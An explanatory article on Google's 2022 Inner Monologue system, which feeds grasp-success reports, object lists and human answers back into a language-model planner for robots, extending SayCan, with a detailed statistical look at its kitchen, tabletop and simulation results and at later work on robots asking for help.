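# Inner Monologue: Google's 2022 system for feeding results back to a language model that plans for a robot

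## SayCan, the Everyday Robots machine and the feedback that was missing

Inner Monologue is a system for planning a robot's actions with a language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next. The model picks the robot's steps one at a time. As the robot works, the system adds short notes on how things are going to the text the model uses to choose the next step. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) was published on 12 July 2022 and lists all seventeen authors under Robotics at Google, a research group inside the company. They presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning that December, and the proceedings version is Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023). The name comes from the way people talk themselves through a fiddly job. Someone looking for the right key to a lock might think, "This one doesn't fit, try another, that one turned."

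The researchers built versions for a simulated tabletop, a real tabletop and an office kitchen. The kitchen version extends SayCan, a method Google had published three months earlier that let a language model plan for a robot fetching drinks and throwing away cans. SayCan had no way to tell its planner (the language model choosing the next step) that a step had gone wrong.

### The robot and its skills

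The kitchen robot is a wheeled base with a single arm, a two-fingered gripper and a colour camera. The arm has seven degrees of freedom, meaning seven independent ways to move. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) used the robot in an office kitchen and a mock-up of it for the SayCan paper, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. The setup had 15 objects, including soda cans, bags of chips, an apple and a sponge, and five locations that the robot knew in advance: two counters, a table, the trash can and the place where the user stands.

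The robot came from Everyday Robots, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet. The project wanted robots to do useful work in the "messy, unstructured spaces of our everyday lives", as its head, Brøndmo (2021), wrote in *Everyday robots are (slowly) leaving the lab*. *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs* (Wessling, 2023) reports that the project taught more than a hundred robots to wipe cafeteria tables and sort trash before Alphabet closed it in early 2023, during a round of about 12,000 layoffs. Its technology went to DeepMind's robotics effort, according to *Everyday Robots*, a page by X, the Alphabet laboratory where the project began. Four of SayCan's authors worked at Everyday Robots. The project also supplied the hardware for Inner Monologue, but none of that paper's authors lists it as an affiliation.

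A skill, in both papers, is a short action that the robot can already perform, such as "pick up the sponge". Each has a text label and a control program that turns camera images into movements. The team taught the robot to pick things up mostly by imitation. Operators held virtual-reality controllers, and the robot's arm copied their hand movements. They recorded 68,000 demonstrations with 10 robots over 11 months. The robots also ran learned skills on their own 276,000 times, and the team added 12,000 successful attempts to the training data. An attempt counted as a success if two of three people judging the video agreed that it was. Huang and colleagues used control programs built from the same data.

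Other skills are not learned this way. The robot drives to a location using a map and a conventional path planner. It puts an object down by following a script that lowers the arm until it touches a surface and then opens the gripper.

The control program for a learned skill determines when to stop, and it stops by issuing a "terminate" command. This command indicates that the movement is over, but not whether the sponge is in the gripper.

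Alongside the control programs, the team trained value functions. A value function estimates how likely a skill is to succeed, based on the robot's current camera image. The team trained these functions by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, mostly in a simulator whose images they altered to look like real ones. A successful attempt earned 1 and a failed one earned 0. A skill that works seven times in ten from a given position therefore earns 0.7 on average, so an estimate of the average reward is also an estimate of the chance of success. Roboticists also call this an affordance function, because an affordance is something that a situation allows one to do. When the robot faces an empty stretch of floor, every "pick up" skill gets a low value.

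### How SayCan chooses a step

The language model works from a prompt, which is the text it receives before it answers. SayCan's prompt contains worked examples followed by the user's instruction. In one example, a person asks for a sponge to be moved from the counter to the sink, and the answer is a numbered list: find a sponge, pick up the sponge, go to the sink, put down the sponge, done. On 50 instructions in a text-only simulator, Ahn and colleagues got complete, correct plans 10% of the time with no examples and 88% of the time with all 17.

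From there the method is a loop.

1. The language model scores every skill. It does not write freely. The system tries each skill's label as the next entry in the list and reads off the probability that the model assigns to those words.
2. The value functions score every skill from the current camera image.
3. The system multiplies the two scores, and the robot runs the skill with the highest product.
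4. The system appends the name of that skill to the prompt.
5. The loop starts again, and ends when the winning entry is "done".

Scoring a fixed list of actions limits the model to what the robot can do. A language model that writes its own answer to "how would a robot bring me an apple" might suggest going to a store and buying one, which is reasonable but doesn't help a robot working in a kitchen.

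Written as a formula, with lighter notation than the paper's, the score of a skill *k* is

**score(k) = P(k | i, h) × P(success | k, s)**

Here *i* is the instruction, *h* is the list of skills chosen so far, and *s* is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The first factor comes from the language model and represents the chance that *k* is the right thing to do next. The second comes from the value function. Ahn and colleagues justify multiplying them by assuming that a skill that succeeds advances the task with the probability the language model assigns it, and that a skill that fails does not advance the task. The first assumption is generous, since the probability of a phrase in a text is only a stand-in for the usefulness of an action, but it lets the system rank skills by a single number.

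One of the paper's test instructions is "I spilled my coke, can you bring me something to clean it up?" In this example, the robot is standing next to the user and no sponge is in view. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| find a coke can | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
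| done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The language model on its own would have made the robot grasp at nothing. The value function lowers that option's score almost to zero, so the system selects "find a sponge" instead. The paper shows a real run with the same two skills and the same result.

Only some of the values are learned. The team rescaled the "pick up" estimates by trial, so that a raw value of 0.2 or less counts as zero and 0.5 or more counts as one. The values for driving skills are based on distance. "Put down" has a fixed value of 1.0, and "done" has a fixed value of 0.1 so that the robot stops when nothing else is feasible.

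Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, from single actions to chains of ten or more steps. The plan rate is the share of instructions for which the system chose a correct sequence of skills, even if the robot failed to carry them out. The execution rate is the share that the robot completed. The first version of the paper, in April 2022, used a Google language model called FLAN and reported a plan rate of 70% and an execution rate of 61%. In August the team switched to PaLM, a larger model, and the rates rose to 84% and 74%. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) also gives the plan rates without value functions, which were 38% for FLAN and 67% for PaLM. PaLM alone therefore planned almost as well as FLAN with value functions, but adding them to PaLM still raised its plan rate by 17 points. This was all laboratory work, and Everyday Robots noted at the time that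 the PaLM version ran only on prototypes.

### A failed grasp that reads like a finished one

SayCan uses feedback in its learned control programs, which take in new camera images throughout a movement, and in its value functions, which take in the current scene before every choice. None of this feedback reaches the language model that does the planning. In the formula, the state *s* appears only in the second factor, and the language model receives only the instruction *i* and the list of skill names *h*. The formula accounts for the probability of failure before a step, but after the step, the skill's name is added to the list whether or not the skill succeeded.

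Go back to the spilled coke. The robot has driven to the counter, the sponge is in view, and "pick up the sponge" wins the next round. The gripper closes badly, the sponge slips out and stays on the counter, and the control program terminates. The system appends the second step. The prompt now lists "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge", word for word what it would list after a perfect grasp. With made-up numbers again:

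| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| bring it to you | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.760 |
| put down the sponge | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.080 |
| pick up the sponge | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.036 |
| done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The robot drives to the user with an empty gripper.

The value function correctly gives "pick up the sponge" a high value, because the sponge is in plain view and the robot could try again. But multiplying the language model's score by a number between zero and one can't raise it, so even a value of 1.00 would leave the second attempt at 0.04. Value functions can rule out a high-scoring step that the robot can't perform, but they can't promote a step to which the language model gives a low score. Nor do they rule out "bring it to you", since the robot can drive across a kitchen with an empty gripper. If anything, the worked examples in SayCan's prompt make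 the problem worse, because every step in them succeeds the first time and the model continues a pattern in which nobody picks up the same sponge twice.

The planner next selects "put down the sponge". The appendix of the SayCan paper justifies the fixed value of 1.0 by saying that language is enough to establish that putting down comes after picking up. The steps are listed in that order, but the robot is holding the sponge only if the grasp worked. The body of the paper contradicts the appendix and describes the value of "put down" as depending on the state of the gripper. Such a check would catch the empty gripper at this point, but the robot has already left the sponge behind, and the prompt would still list it as picked up. The planner then selects "done". Under SayCan's own measures, this run has a correct plan and a failed execution.

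With PaLM, SayCan produced a correct plan for 84% of instructions and successfully carried out 74%, so about one good plan in eight failed during execution. In a small extra test with drawers, Ahn and colleagues report correct plans every time on three instructions but successful execution only a third of the time, mainly because the robot did not pull the drawer open far enough or did not close it fully. Better information would not fix all of these failures. Telling the planner that the drawer is half shut helps only if a second attempt has a decent chance of working or another skill can do the job. The ordinary test also understates the problem in one respect, since nobody was trying to make the skills fail. When Huang and colleagues later did so on purpose, SayCan rarely finished a task.

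The SayCan team acknowledged this gap in the April version of their paper, writing that SayCan copes poorly when a skill fails after its value function has rated it highly. They suggested that a suitable prompt might get the language model to correct itself. In the August version, they explained that SayCan gets feedback from its surroundings only through the value functions, at the moment of each decision, and they cited Inner Monologue as the work that extends SayCan to deal with this. More than half of the Inner Monologue authors had also worked on SayCan, so many of them were fixing a limitation of their own system.

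Huang and colleagues say that SayCan and an earlier planner by Huang, which had no value functions, both plan as if the robot will carry out every step successfully. They add closed-loop feedback, meaning that the planner receives information about the result of each step before it chooses the next one. In the kitchen, they kept SayCan's value functions and the multiplication but changed *h*, which had been a list of skill names and now also includes text about what happened when the robot tried them.

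## How results, scenes and human answers enter the prompt

Huang and colleagues added short pieces of text to the planner's record. In the kitchen, these are notes in square brackets, such as "[success: no]" or "[scene: coke can, apple]", placed after the name of the skill the robot has just tried. The planner scores the skills from a prompt that includes these notes, and the loop otherwise works as in SayCan.

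In the spilled-coke example, the language model gave a second attempt to grasp the sponge a score of 0.04, and no value function could raise it. Adding a note that the first grasp failed changes the text the model uses to compute that score, so the score can rise. The value functions still pass nothing to the language model.

Huang and colleagues used a pretrained language model without retraining it, and put worked examples in front of the instruction. The kitchen prompt opens with a two-sentence greeting from a robot in an office kitchen, followed by 16 examples. The prompt includes no explanation of the brackets, so the model has to infer their meaning from the pattern in the examples.

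### One task from the kitchen prompt

In one of the 16 examples, a person asks for a fruit. The table follows the list the planner is supposed to imitate.

| Skill | Note after it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| find an orange | none | The planner has settled on a fruit |
| pick up the orange | [scene: apple, redbull] | No orange is in view |
| pick up the apple | [success: no] | The planner has switched fruit, but the grasp fails |
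| pick up the apple | none | The second grasp works |
| bring it to you | none | The robot drives to the person |
| put down the apple | none | The task is over, and the next entry is "done" |

The other examples follow the same two patterns. "[success: no]" occurs ten times in the prompt, and the next line always repeats the skill that failed. In five places, the object the robot has just tried to pick up is missing from the list of objects, and the planner always chooses something on the list instead, such as a pretzel in place of a Twix. All five of those instructions are loose, like "bring me some snacks", so a substitute is fine, but no example covers a person who wants only one particular thing, such as an orange.

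The prompt never includes "[success: yes]". After a successful grasp, the system adds only the skill's name, which keeps the prompt short but makes a success look the same as a missing report. For the real tabletop, Huang and colleagues used a different format, adding "Successful action: True" or "Successful action: False" after every move.

### Judging whether a skill worked

Success feedback requires a way to judge from the scene whether an action worked. In the simulator, a script could read the blocks' true positions, and on the real tabletop, a few rules about the objects' detected positions were enough. For the kitchen, the team trained two classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers of equal length. Its training raises the dot product of matching lists (the sum of the products of their corresponding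 entries), so a high value indicates a good match.

The "foresight" model takes an image from before the skill, an image from after it, and the skill's name. It outputs the probability that the robot accomplished that skill between the two images.

The "hindsight" model receives the images without the name and works out which skill they show. It combines the images into one vector *z*, compares *z* with the vector *t* of every skill's name, and converts the results into probabilities:

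**P(k | images) = exp(z · t_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z · t_j / T)**

Here *k* is one skill, the sum runs over all skills, and *T*, a number learned in training, controls how strongly the best match dominates. During training, the model has to find the right skill name for each set of images in a batch, and the right images for each name.

The system reports success only if the foresight probability passes a threshold and the hindsight model ranks the same skill first. Suppose the robot reaches for an apple but picks up the orange beside it. The foresight model might give "pick up the apple" a high probability, because the arm went down and a fruit came up. Huang and colleagues used the hindsight model to distinguish between skills the robot might have performed, and here it can rank "pick up the orange" higher. The hindsight model would be a poor judge of failure on its own, because its probabilities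 always add up to one and some skill ranks first even when the gripper has closed on air. The foresight threshold is there to reject that case.

Requiring agreement makes a false "yes" rarer and a false "no" more common. If the foresight model passed 95% of good grasps and the hindsight model recognised 90% of them, with independent errors, about one good grasp in seven would still get a "no". (These rates are made up.)

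That is probably preferable, because after a false "no" the planner just repeats the skill, and the robot wastes time trying to pick up a sponge it is already holding. After a false "yes" the system adds no note, and the robot drives off with an empty gripper, as SayCan's did. The object list doesn't help much here, because an object can be in view whether or not the robot has grasped it. In one worked example, the list contains a coke after both the failed grasp and the successful one. Robots no longer need a purpose-built pair of classifiers to detect success. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* lists success detection from images and video among the strengths of a general robotics model.

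### Lists of objects and lists of goals

In the kitchen, a person provided the object feedback by looking at the scene and typing what was there. The planner therefore received better object lists than it would have from a camera.

In a side test on 10 episodes, Huang and colleagues checked how two automatic detectors, ViLD and MDETR, would have done. Precision is the share of listed objects that are really there, and recall is the share of objects present that are listed. ViLD had a precision of 85.7% and a recall of 72.0%, while MDETR had a precision of 39.6% and a recall of 87.5%. At those rates, if a counter held eight objects, ViLD would list about seven names, six of them right, and MDETR would list about 18, seven of them right. Ten episodes is a small sample, but the difference in precision is too large to be explained by sample size alone.

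If the detector misses the orange, the planner gives up on it even though it is in plain sight, and the person gets an apple instead. A false detection can send the robot after an object that isn't there, and with MDETR more than half the listed names would be false. The kitchen system has some protection against this because its value functions use the camera image rather than the list, so they would probably give a low value to grasping an orange that isn't there. They don't help when the planner never proposes an orange that is there, so in the kitchen ViLD's missed objects might well do more harm than its false detections.

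The team used MDETR to detect objects on the real tabletop, which held only a few blocks or toy groceries. The prompt there has two lists, one of visible objects and one of objects that the camera saw earlier but can't see now. When the robot puts a brown block on top of a purple one, the purple block moves to the second list.

Scene feedback, which Huang and colleagues used only in the simulated tabletop test, tracks progress towards the goal. The planner in that test, OpenAI's language model InstructGPT, first turns the instruction into a list of sub-goals on a line labelled "Robot thought". If told to move three blocks to the top left corner, it writes one sentence for each block. After every move, a script with access to the simulator's true state lists the sub-goals the robot has reached. The planner then writes another "Robot thought" line about what remains, followed by the next action.

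In the worked example for this instruction, the robot places the cyan block, fails once with the yellow one, tries again and succeeds. It then moves the brown block to the corner, but the cyan block is no longer on the list of completed goals, presumably because the robot knocked it away. The planner sends the robot back for it. Success feedback would not have shown this problem, because the last move, with the brown block, had worked. The method depends on the planner listing the right sub-goals in its first thought. If it misreads the instruction and lists the wrong ones, the script will report progress towards those.

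### Asking a person

The planner can also request information from a person. Huang and colleagues tried this as a case study in the kitchen, with a separate prompt of 11 examples. After each step the planner outputs either "and continue", which leads straight to the next skill, or "and ask", which is followed by a free-form question. The question and the person's answer stay in the prompt and so affect every later choice.

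In one example, a person asks the robot to put any food item from the table next to the microwave. The robot goes to the table, and the planner outputs a question about what food is there. The person answers that there are kettle chips and an apple. The planner has the robot find the chips, then outputs a question about whether the person wants them. The person replies that the apple would be better, and the remaining steps all concern the apple.

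The planner can get any of the other kinds of feedback by asking a person instead. Elsewhere in the prompt, it asks whether a thin Snickers bar is in the gripper, what is inside a drawer, and whether the drawer is now empty. It also asks about preferences, which no detector could supply. People can also interrupt the robot, as when one asks for an energy bar just as it is putting down the tea.

The prompt has no rule for when to ask a question. The planner has 11 examples to imitate, containing eight questions in total, and some of the examples are odd. In one, the robot picks up a sponge three times in a row, with "and continue" after each attempt and no sign that anything went wrong. The other kitchen prompt has two failure notes at this point in the same task, so someone probably deleted the notes and left the retries in.

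Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) criticised this way of deciding in *Robots That Ask For Help*. They argued that using examples to get a robot to ask takes careful prompt-writing to keep it from relying on people too much, and gives the user no way to set how often the robot should get things right. Three members of the team had also worked on Inner Monologue. In their method, KnowNo, the language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the method adds an E for "an option not listed here". The model assigns a probability to each letter, and the system discards options whose probability is below a cutoff. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

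The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique for turning unreliable probabilities into sets of answers with a known error rate. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios and labelled the right answer in each. A scenario's score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score indicates a bad miss. With *N* scenarios and a tolerated error rate ε, the rule is

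**q = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score; keep option y if P(y) ≥ 1 − q**

For 400 scenarios and an error rate of 15%, *q* is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.8, every option with a probability of at least 0.2 stays in. The score of a new scenario drawn in the same way is equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions among the old scores. Since 341 out of 401 is just over 85%, the right answer stays in at least 85% of the time on average. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter version, which lets them reuse one set of scenarios with 99% confidence. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a worse model leaves more options in, so the robot asks more often.

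Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in an office kitchen with instructions they had made ambiguous on purpose. It asked for help in 67% of scenarios and planned correctly in 87%. A simpler method, tuned to plan correctly equally often, asked for help in 81%. A robot that never asked planned correctly in 62%.

KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the text describes the objects correctly, that the person answers truthfully, and that the robot can carry out whichever step it picks. The guarantee doesn't cover failed grasps, so KnowNo complements success feedback but can't replace it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption about the robot's skills. The robot generates ten candidate movements, a learned simulator predicts how each would turn out, and a model that handles images and text describes the outcomes in words. The options are those descriptions plus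 "none of the above", and a calibrated cutoff again determines which survive. If several outcomes survive, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" survives, it asks a person to take over the controls and learns from the correction. When the task was to put a cup in one of two bins, people had to step in for 6% of the robot's steps, counting a question as one step, compared with 10% when a person watched throughout and decided when to intervene.

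Choosing when to ask for help can improve a robot's success rate even when it asks often. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked in simulation with models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. They trained a small add-on to estimate how far the next movement would stray from an expert's, and called in the expert whenever the estimate was too high. With one of the models, this raised average success from 62.8% to 72.0%, compared with 65.5% when the robot asked equally often but at random moments. However, the robot called for the expert at 49% of its decision points, which was feasible only because the expert was another program.

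Models are also poor at detecting when they lack information. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, collected 1,636 questions about indoor scenes that could not be answered from the available video. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined to answer 43% of them, while people declined 91%. When the question could refer to several objects, such as "the white cabinet" in a room with more than one, the model declined only 4% of the time.

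Inner Monologue does better with a newer language model. Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, reran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 400 simulated tabletop trials, three quarters of them ambiguous. It correctly decided whether to ask a question in 76% of trials and completed the task in 68%. Their own method, in which the model looks up objects and their relations step by step before deciding, reached 80% and 78%. When the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't on the table, Inner Monologue asked a question in 81% of trials but completed only 48%, under a rule that ended a trial at once if the planner gave the wrong reason for asking. When two objects fitted the description, Inner Monologue completed 62% of tasks and the new method 51%.

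### Failures in the original system

Huang and colleagues trace Inner Monologue's failures to errors in success detection, control and planning. The success detector can report failure when a skill has succeeded, or success when it has failed. Control errors arise in the skills themselves, and feedback can only partly correct them.

Huang and colleagues report planning errors in which the planner ignored the feedback and proposed skills involving objects that were not in the scene. One possible cause is that none of the 16 examples in the kitchen prompt has a failure note together with a list that lacks the object. The planner would receive that combination whenever the robot reached for, say, an absent orange. The attempt would fail, a working detector would add "[success: no]", and the feedback would be "[success: no][scene: apple, redbull]". In the prompt's five examples of a missing object,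 the failed attempt to pick it up is followed by a list of objects but no "[success: no]". In all ten places where "[success: no]" occurs, the next line repeats the same skill.

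## What the kitchen and tabletop experiments measured

Huang and colleagues ran their main test in a mock office kitchen, where they compared SayCan with two versions of Inner Monologue, one that added success feedback and one that added both success and object feedback. The planner was the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM.

The 120 runs covered eight instructions in three families. Four were manipulation tasks: "pick up a soda", "pick up a snack", "pick up a caffeinated drink" and "pick up the jalapeno or kettle chips". Two also involved driving, which the team called mobile manipulation. In one, the robot had to throw away the soda on the table, and in the other it had to respond to a spilled coke. The last two were drawer tasks, in which the robot had to leave a drawer open in one and put a coke in a drawer in the other.

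In some runs, people interfered to make a skill fail. Some failures only required the robot to try again, while others required the planner to choose a different skill. Skills also fail without interference, but causing failures deliberately meant that all three systems faced the same kind of problem.

| Task family | SayCan | Success feedback | Object and success feedback | Runs per system (inferred) |
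|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, undisturbed | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 8 |
| Mobile manipulation, undisturbed | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 4 |
| Drawers, undisturbed | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% | 6 |
| Manipulation, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 8 (12 for the third system) |
| Mobile manipulation, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% | 4 |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 9 |
| Total | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% | 39 (about 43 for the third system) |

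SayCan almost never recovered from a disturbance. This result was almost certain in advance, because its planner receives no signal when a skill fails. The undisturbed runs are closer to ordinary use, and in them success feedback alone made very little difference.

### The runs behind the percentages

Huang and colleagues give a percentage for each cell and a total of 120 runs, but not the number of runs in each cell. The last column of the table is inferred from the percentages, as is everything below that depends on it.

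The inferred counts reproduce every percentage for the first two systems. By these counts, SayCan succeeded in 12 of 39 runs and the system with success feedback in 19 of 39. Success feedback raised the number of successes from 11 to 12 out of 18 in the undisturbed runs, and from 1 to 7 out of 21 in the disturbed runs. The 12.5-point gain in the first row of the table comes from one additional successful run.

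The third system's percentages are harder to match to run counts. No number of successes out of eight gives 33.3%. Four out of twelve does, but the total would then be 26 out of 43, which is 60.5% rather than 60.4%, and the three systems would have 121 runs instead of 120.

A two-proportion test gives the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if two systems were equally good. The test results here do not come from the paper. The chance is about 0.1 for SayCan against Inner Monologue with success feedback alone, and below 0.01 for SayCan against the version with both kinds of feedback. The kitchen runs are therefore fairly good evidence that the complete system beats SayCan, and weaker evidence that success feedback alone does. On the disturbed runs alone, an exact version of the test for 1 against 7 successes gives a chance just under 0.05. The gap between the two Inner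 Monologue versions, 48.7% and 60.4%, could easily be luck, since the chance of a gap that large is about 0.3.

These calculations treat every run as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each system received each instruction about five times, and a planner that always takes the highest-scoring skill will tend to repeat its choices. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that shared setups and operators can also make robot trials resemble one another. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, makes the related point that the strength of a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of runs. By the same reasoning, a general claim about kitchen instructions rests on eight cases here, however often the robot repeated them.

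According to the review, measuring one success rate to within ten points takes about 100 real runs. Distinguishing two systems that differ by twenty points takes 57 matched pairs of runs. Success feedback beat SayCan by 18 points with 39 runs each, so the kitchen test was too small to settle that comparison.

Small samples were normal in robotics at the time, and papers often left out the counts. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the number of runs in every condition. In one of its examples, a robot flips and serves a pancake in 15 of 18 attempts under one control program and 11 of 17 under another. If every success rate was equally plausible before the trials, there is an 11% chance that the second program is better. By the same method, the kitchen counts give SayCan about a 5% chance of being better than the version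 with success feedback. For the undisturbed runs alone, the chance is more than one in three.

Some groups now run much larger tests. The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, also used eight real-world tasks, but with 50 runs per task for each control program and condition, or 1,800 in total. The evaluators, at Toyota Research Institute, didn't know which program was running. The order was random, and the evaluators used an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places for each program. Huang and colleagues describe no blinding, though precautions like these would have been especially useful in the kitchen, where people caused the failures by hand and could have interfered a little more forcefully with one system than another.

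### Object lists from a person, retries from the prompt

Even a much larger kitchen test would have left two problems of interpretation.

A person supplied the object lists, so the best results in the table are weak evidence of how well the robot would do with an automatic detector.

In *DoReMi*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested Inner Monologue in a simulator, where an arm had to stack blocks in a given order. The planner was Vicuna-13B, a much smaller language model than PaLM, and BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, supplied the feedback. To make the task harder, they added up to 3 cm of error to each placement. In one condition, the arm also had a 10% chance per second of dropping the block it was holding. Each figure below comes from 48 episodes.

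| System | Placement errors | Placement errors and drops |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, without feedback | 31% | 21% |
| Repeat each step until BLIP-2 reports success | 74% | 33% |
| Inner Monologue with BLIP-2 | 75% | 34% |
| DoReMi | 86% | 55% |
| Inner Monologue with perfect feedback | 91% | 64% |

With a real detector, Inner Monologue did no better than a fixed rule that repeats each step until it works. Guo and colleagues blame BLIP-2's open-ended scene descriptions, which were too vague to help when a tower collapsed and the planner needed to go back to an earlier block. With perfect descriptions, the planner could do this, and its success rate in the hardest condition nearly doubled. In their own competing method, DoReMi, the language model also writes conditions for BLIP-2 to check while a skill is running. They therefore had a reason to show Inner Monologue's weaknesses, but they also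 reported the perfect-feedback results, which favor it.

Huang and colleagues didn't test a fixed retry rule in the kitchen, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a language model interpreting the feedback and how much from the robot simply trying again.

The other problem is that a planner that retries after "[success: no]" is only following the pattern of the worked examples in its prompt. Many of the test instructions also suit those examples, since all four manipulation tasks give the robot some choice of object and so let it use a substitute.

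The drawer results partly address this objection. None of the 16 examples involves a drawer, yet success feedback raised the number of successful drawer runs with disturbances from zero to four out of nine. The planner apparently applied the pattern to skills it had never been shown failing. Object feedback added no further improvement in these runs, which is unsurprising if the problem was that someone had pushed the drawer shut.

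### The real tabletop

The real tabletop experiment came closer to a fair test of the feedback because no person supplied any of it. A UR5e industrial arm picked up objects by suction, with a camera on its wrist pointed down at the table. InstructGPT planned the actions using automatic success checks and object lists from MDETR.

Huang and colleagues tested each version of the system ten times on each of two tasks. In one, the robot had to finish a tower of three 4 cm blocks, two of which were already stacked. In the other, it had to sort three toy fruits and three bottles from a cluttered plate onto two empty ones. The arm normally made few mistakes, so the team added random errors to its movements. They report errors with a standard deviation of 4 mm and a maximum of 8 mm in the main text but a different size in the appendix, so the difficulty of the test is uncertain.

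| Version of the system | Towers finished, out of 10 | Sorting runs completed, out of 10 | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look at the start | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| Object feedback | 4 | 5 | 45% |
| Success feedback | 4 | 4 | 40% |
| Both kinds of feedback | 10 | 8 | 90% |

At the start of the tower task, two of the three blocks are stacked, and the upper one hides the lower one from the camera. A planner that receives no further view of the table might put the loose block on the stack, which finishes the tower, or move the visible top block onto the loose one, which leaves the hidden block out of the tower. Huang and colleagues estimated that it would choose correctly 50% of the time. With the added movement errors and no second attempts, it finished two towers in ten.

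Object feedback solves the problem of the hidden block, and success feedback prompts a retry when the arm misses, but neither does both. Since both problems can occur in the same run, it makes sense that combining the two kinds of feedback worked much better than using either alone. The combined version succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, compared with nine for object feedback and eight for success feedback. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The smaller gain from either kind alone, over the four successes with a single look, could be due to chance.

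The robot's perfect score on the tower came from only ten attempts, so a 95% interval for its true success rate reaches down to 69%. In an example in *Physical AI*, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 83.2% for a robot that succeeds 20 times out of 20.

The prompt also included a worked example that closely matched this task. Its instruction is "Stack all the blocks", and it begins with two blocks in view. The first attempt fails, the second works, and then a third block appears in the list, which the planner puts on top. Because a block also came into view late in the test, the result shows that the planner could follow this pattern with real cameras and real errors, but not that it could work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

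### Fifty episodes per task in simulation

The simulated tabletop allowed more runs, 50 for each of eight tasks. The scenes had up to four blocks and three bowls, and the team added noise to the images, the chosen pick and place locations, and the final position of each block. Because all the feedback came from the simulator, these results show what the planner did with perfect information.

The team compared Inner Monologue here with CLIPort, a policy trained to turn an image and an instruction directly into pick-and-place moves. They trained CLIPort on 20,000 demonstrations of the four "seen" tasks, which could also supply worked examples for the language model's prompt. CLIPort can't tell when it has finished, so one version always made 15 moves. In the version shown below, the simulator stopped it as soon as the task was complete.

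| Task | CLIPort, told when to stop | Object | Object and success | Object and scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen: pick and place | 74% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Seen: stack all blocks | 32% | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| Seen: all blocks to one corner or side | 32% | 30% | 28% | 30% |
| Seen: all blocks in one bowl | 94% | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| Unseen: blocks in different corners | 0% | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Unseen: blocks in matching bowls | 0% | 56% | 70% | 82% |
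| Unseen: blocks in mismatched bowls | 0% | 62% | 76% | 86% |
| Unseen: stack in one corner or on one side | 0% | 0% | 4% | 6% |

CLIPort failed every episode of the unseen tasks, while the language model, given only a list of objects, succeeded in more than half of the episodes with matching and mismatched bowls. The list doesn't show whether a move has worked, so this part of the advantage comes from the model's ability to interpret the instruction, not from feedback. Adding scene feedback raised success on mismatched bowls from 62% to 86% (31 to 43 episodes), a gain too large to attribute to chance.

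In the version with scene feedback, the planner also wrote "Robot thought" lines. Huang and colleagues found that these lines kept the planner's goals more consistent with the progress reports, but they didn't test the lines without scene feedback. The last column therefore measures the combined effect of scene feedback and the "Robot thought" lines.

CLIPort with a stop signal beat the best version of Inner Monologue on three of the four seen tasks. Two of those leads were one and three episodes out of 50 and mean little. The third was large, with CLIPort succeeding 94% of the time at putting all the blocks in one bowl and Inner Monologue 56%. The stop signal helps because a policy that keeps moving blocks can undo its own work. Without the signal, CLIPort succeeded only 32% of the time on the same task.

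Inner Monologue never succeeded in more than 26% of stacking trials, even with perfect reports of its progress. Placement errors had a standard deviation of 2 cm, which probably matters far more when stacking blocks than when putting one in a bowl. The planner could order another attempt each time a tower fell, but it had only 15 steps. Feedback also barely improved success at moving every block to one corner or side. In both cases, the arm's movements or the layout of the table seem to limit success, and better planning can't do much about either.

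### Demonstrations without counts

Huang and colleagues also describe what they call emergent behaviours, which went beyond the examples in the prompt. They illustrate these with videos and transcripts but give no success rates. They add that the behaviours were of "varying levels of consistency" when the prompt contained nothing similar, so the transcripts show only what the planner could do on occasion.

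In one kitchen example, a person asks the robot to throw away a snack from the nearby counter, changes the request to something on the table, then tells it to finish the previous task. The planner follows both changes and returns to the snack on the counter. In another, a person says "please stop" and the planner chooses "done".

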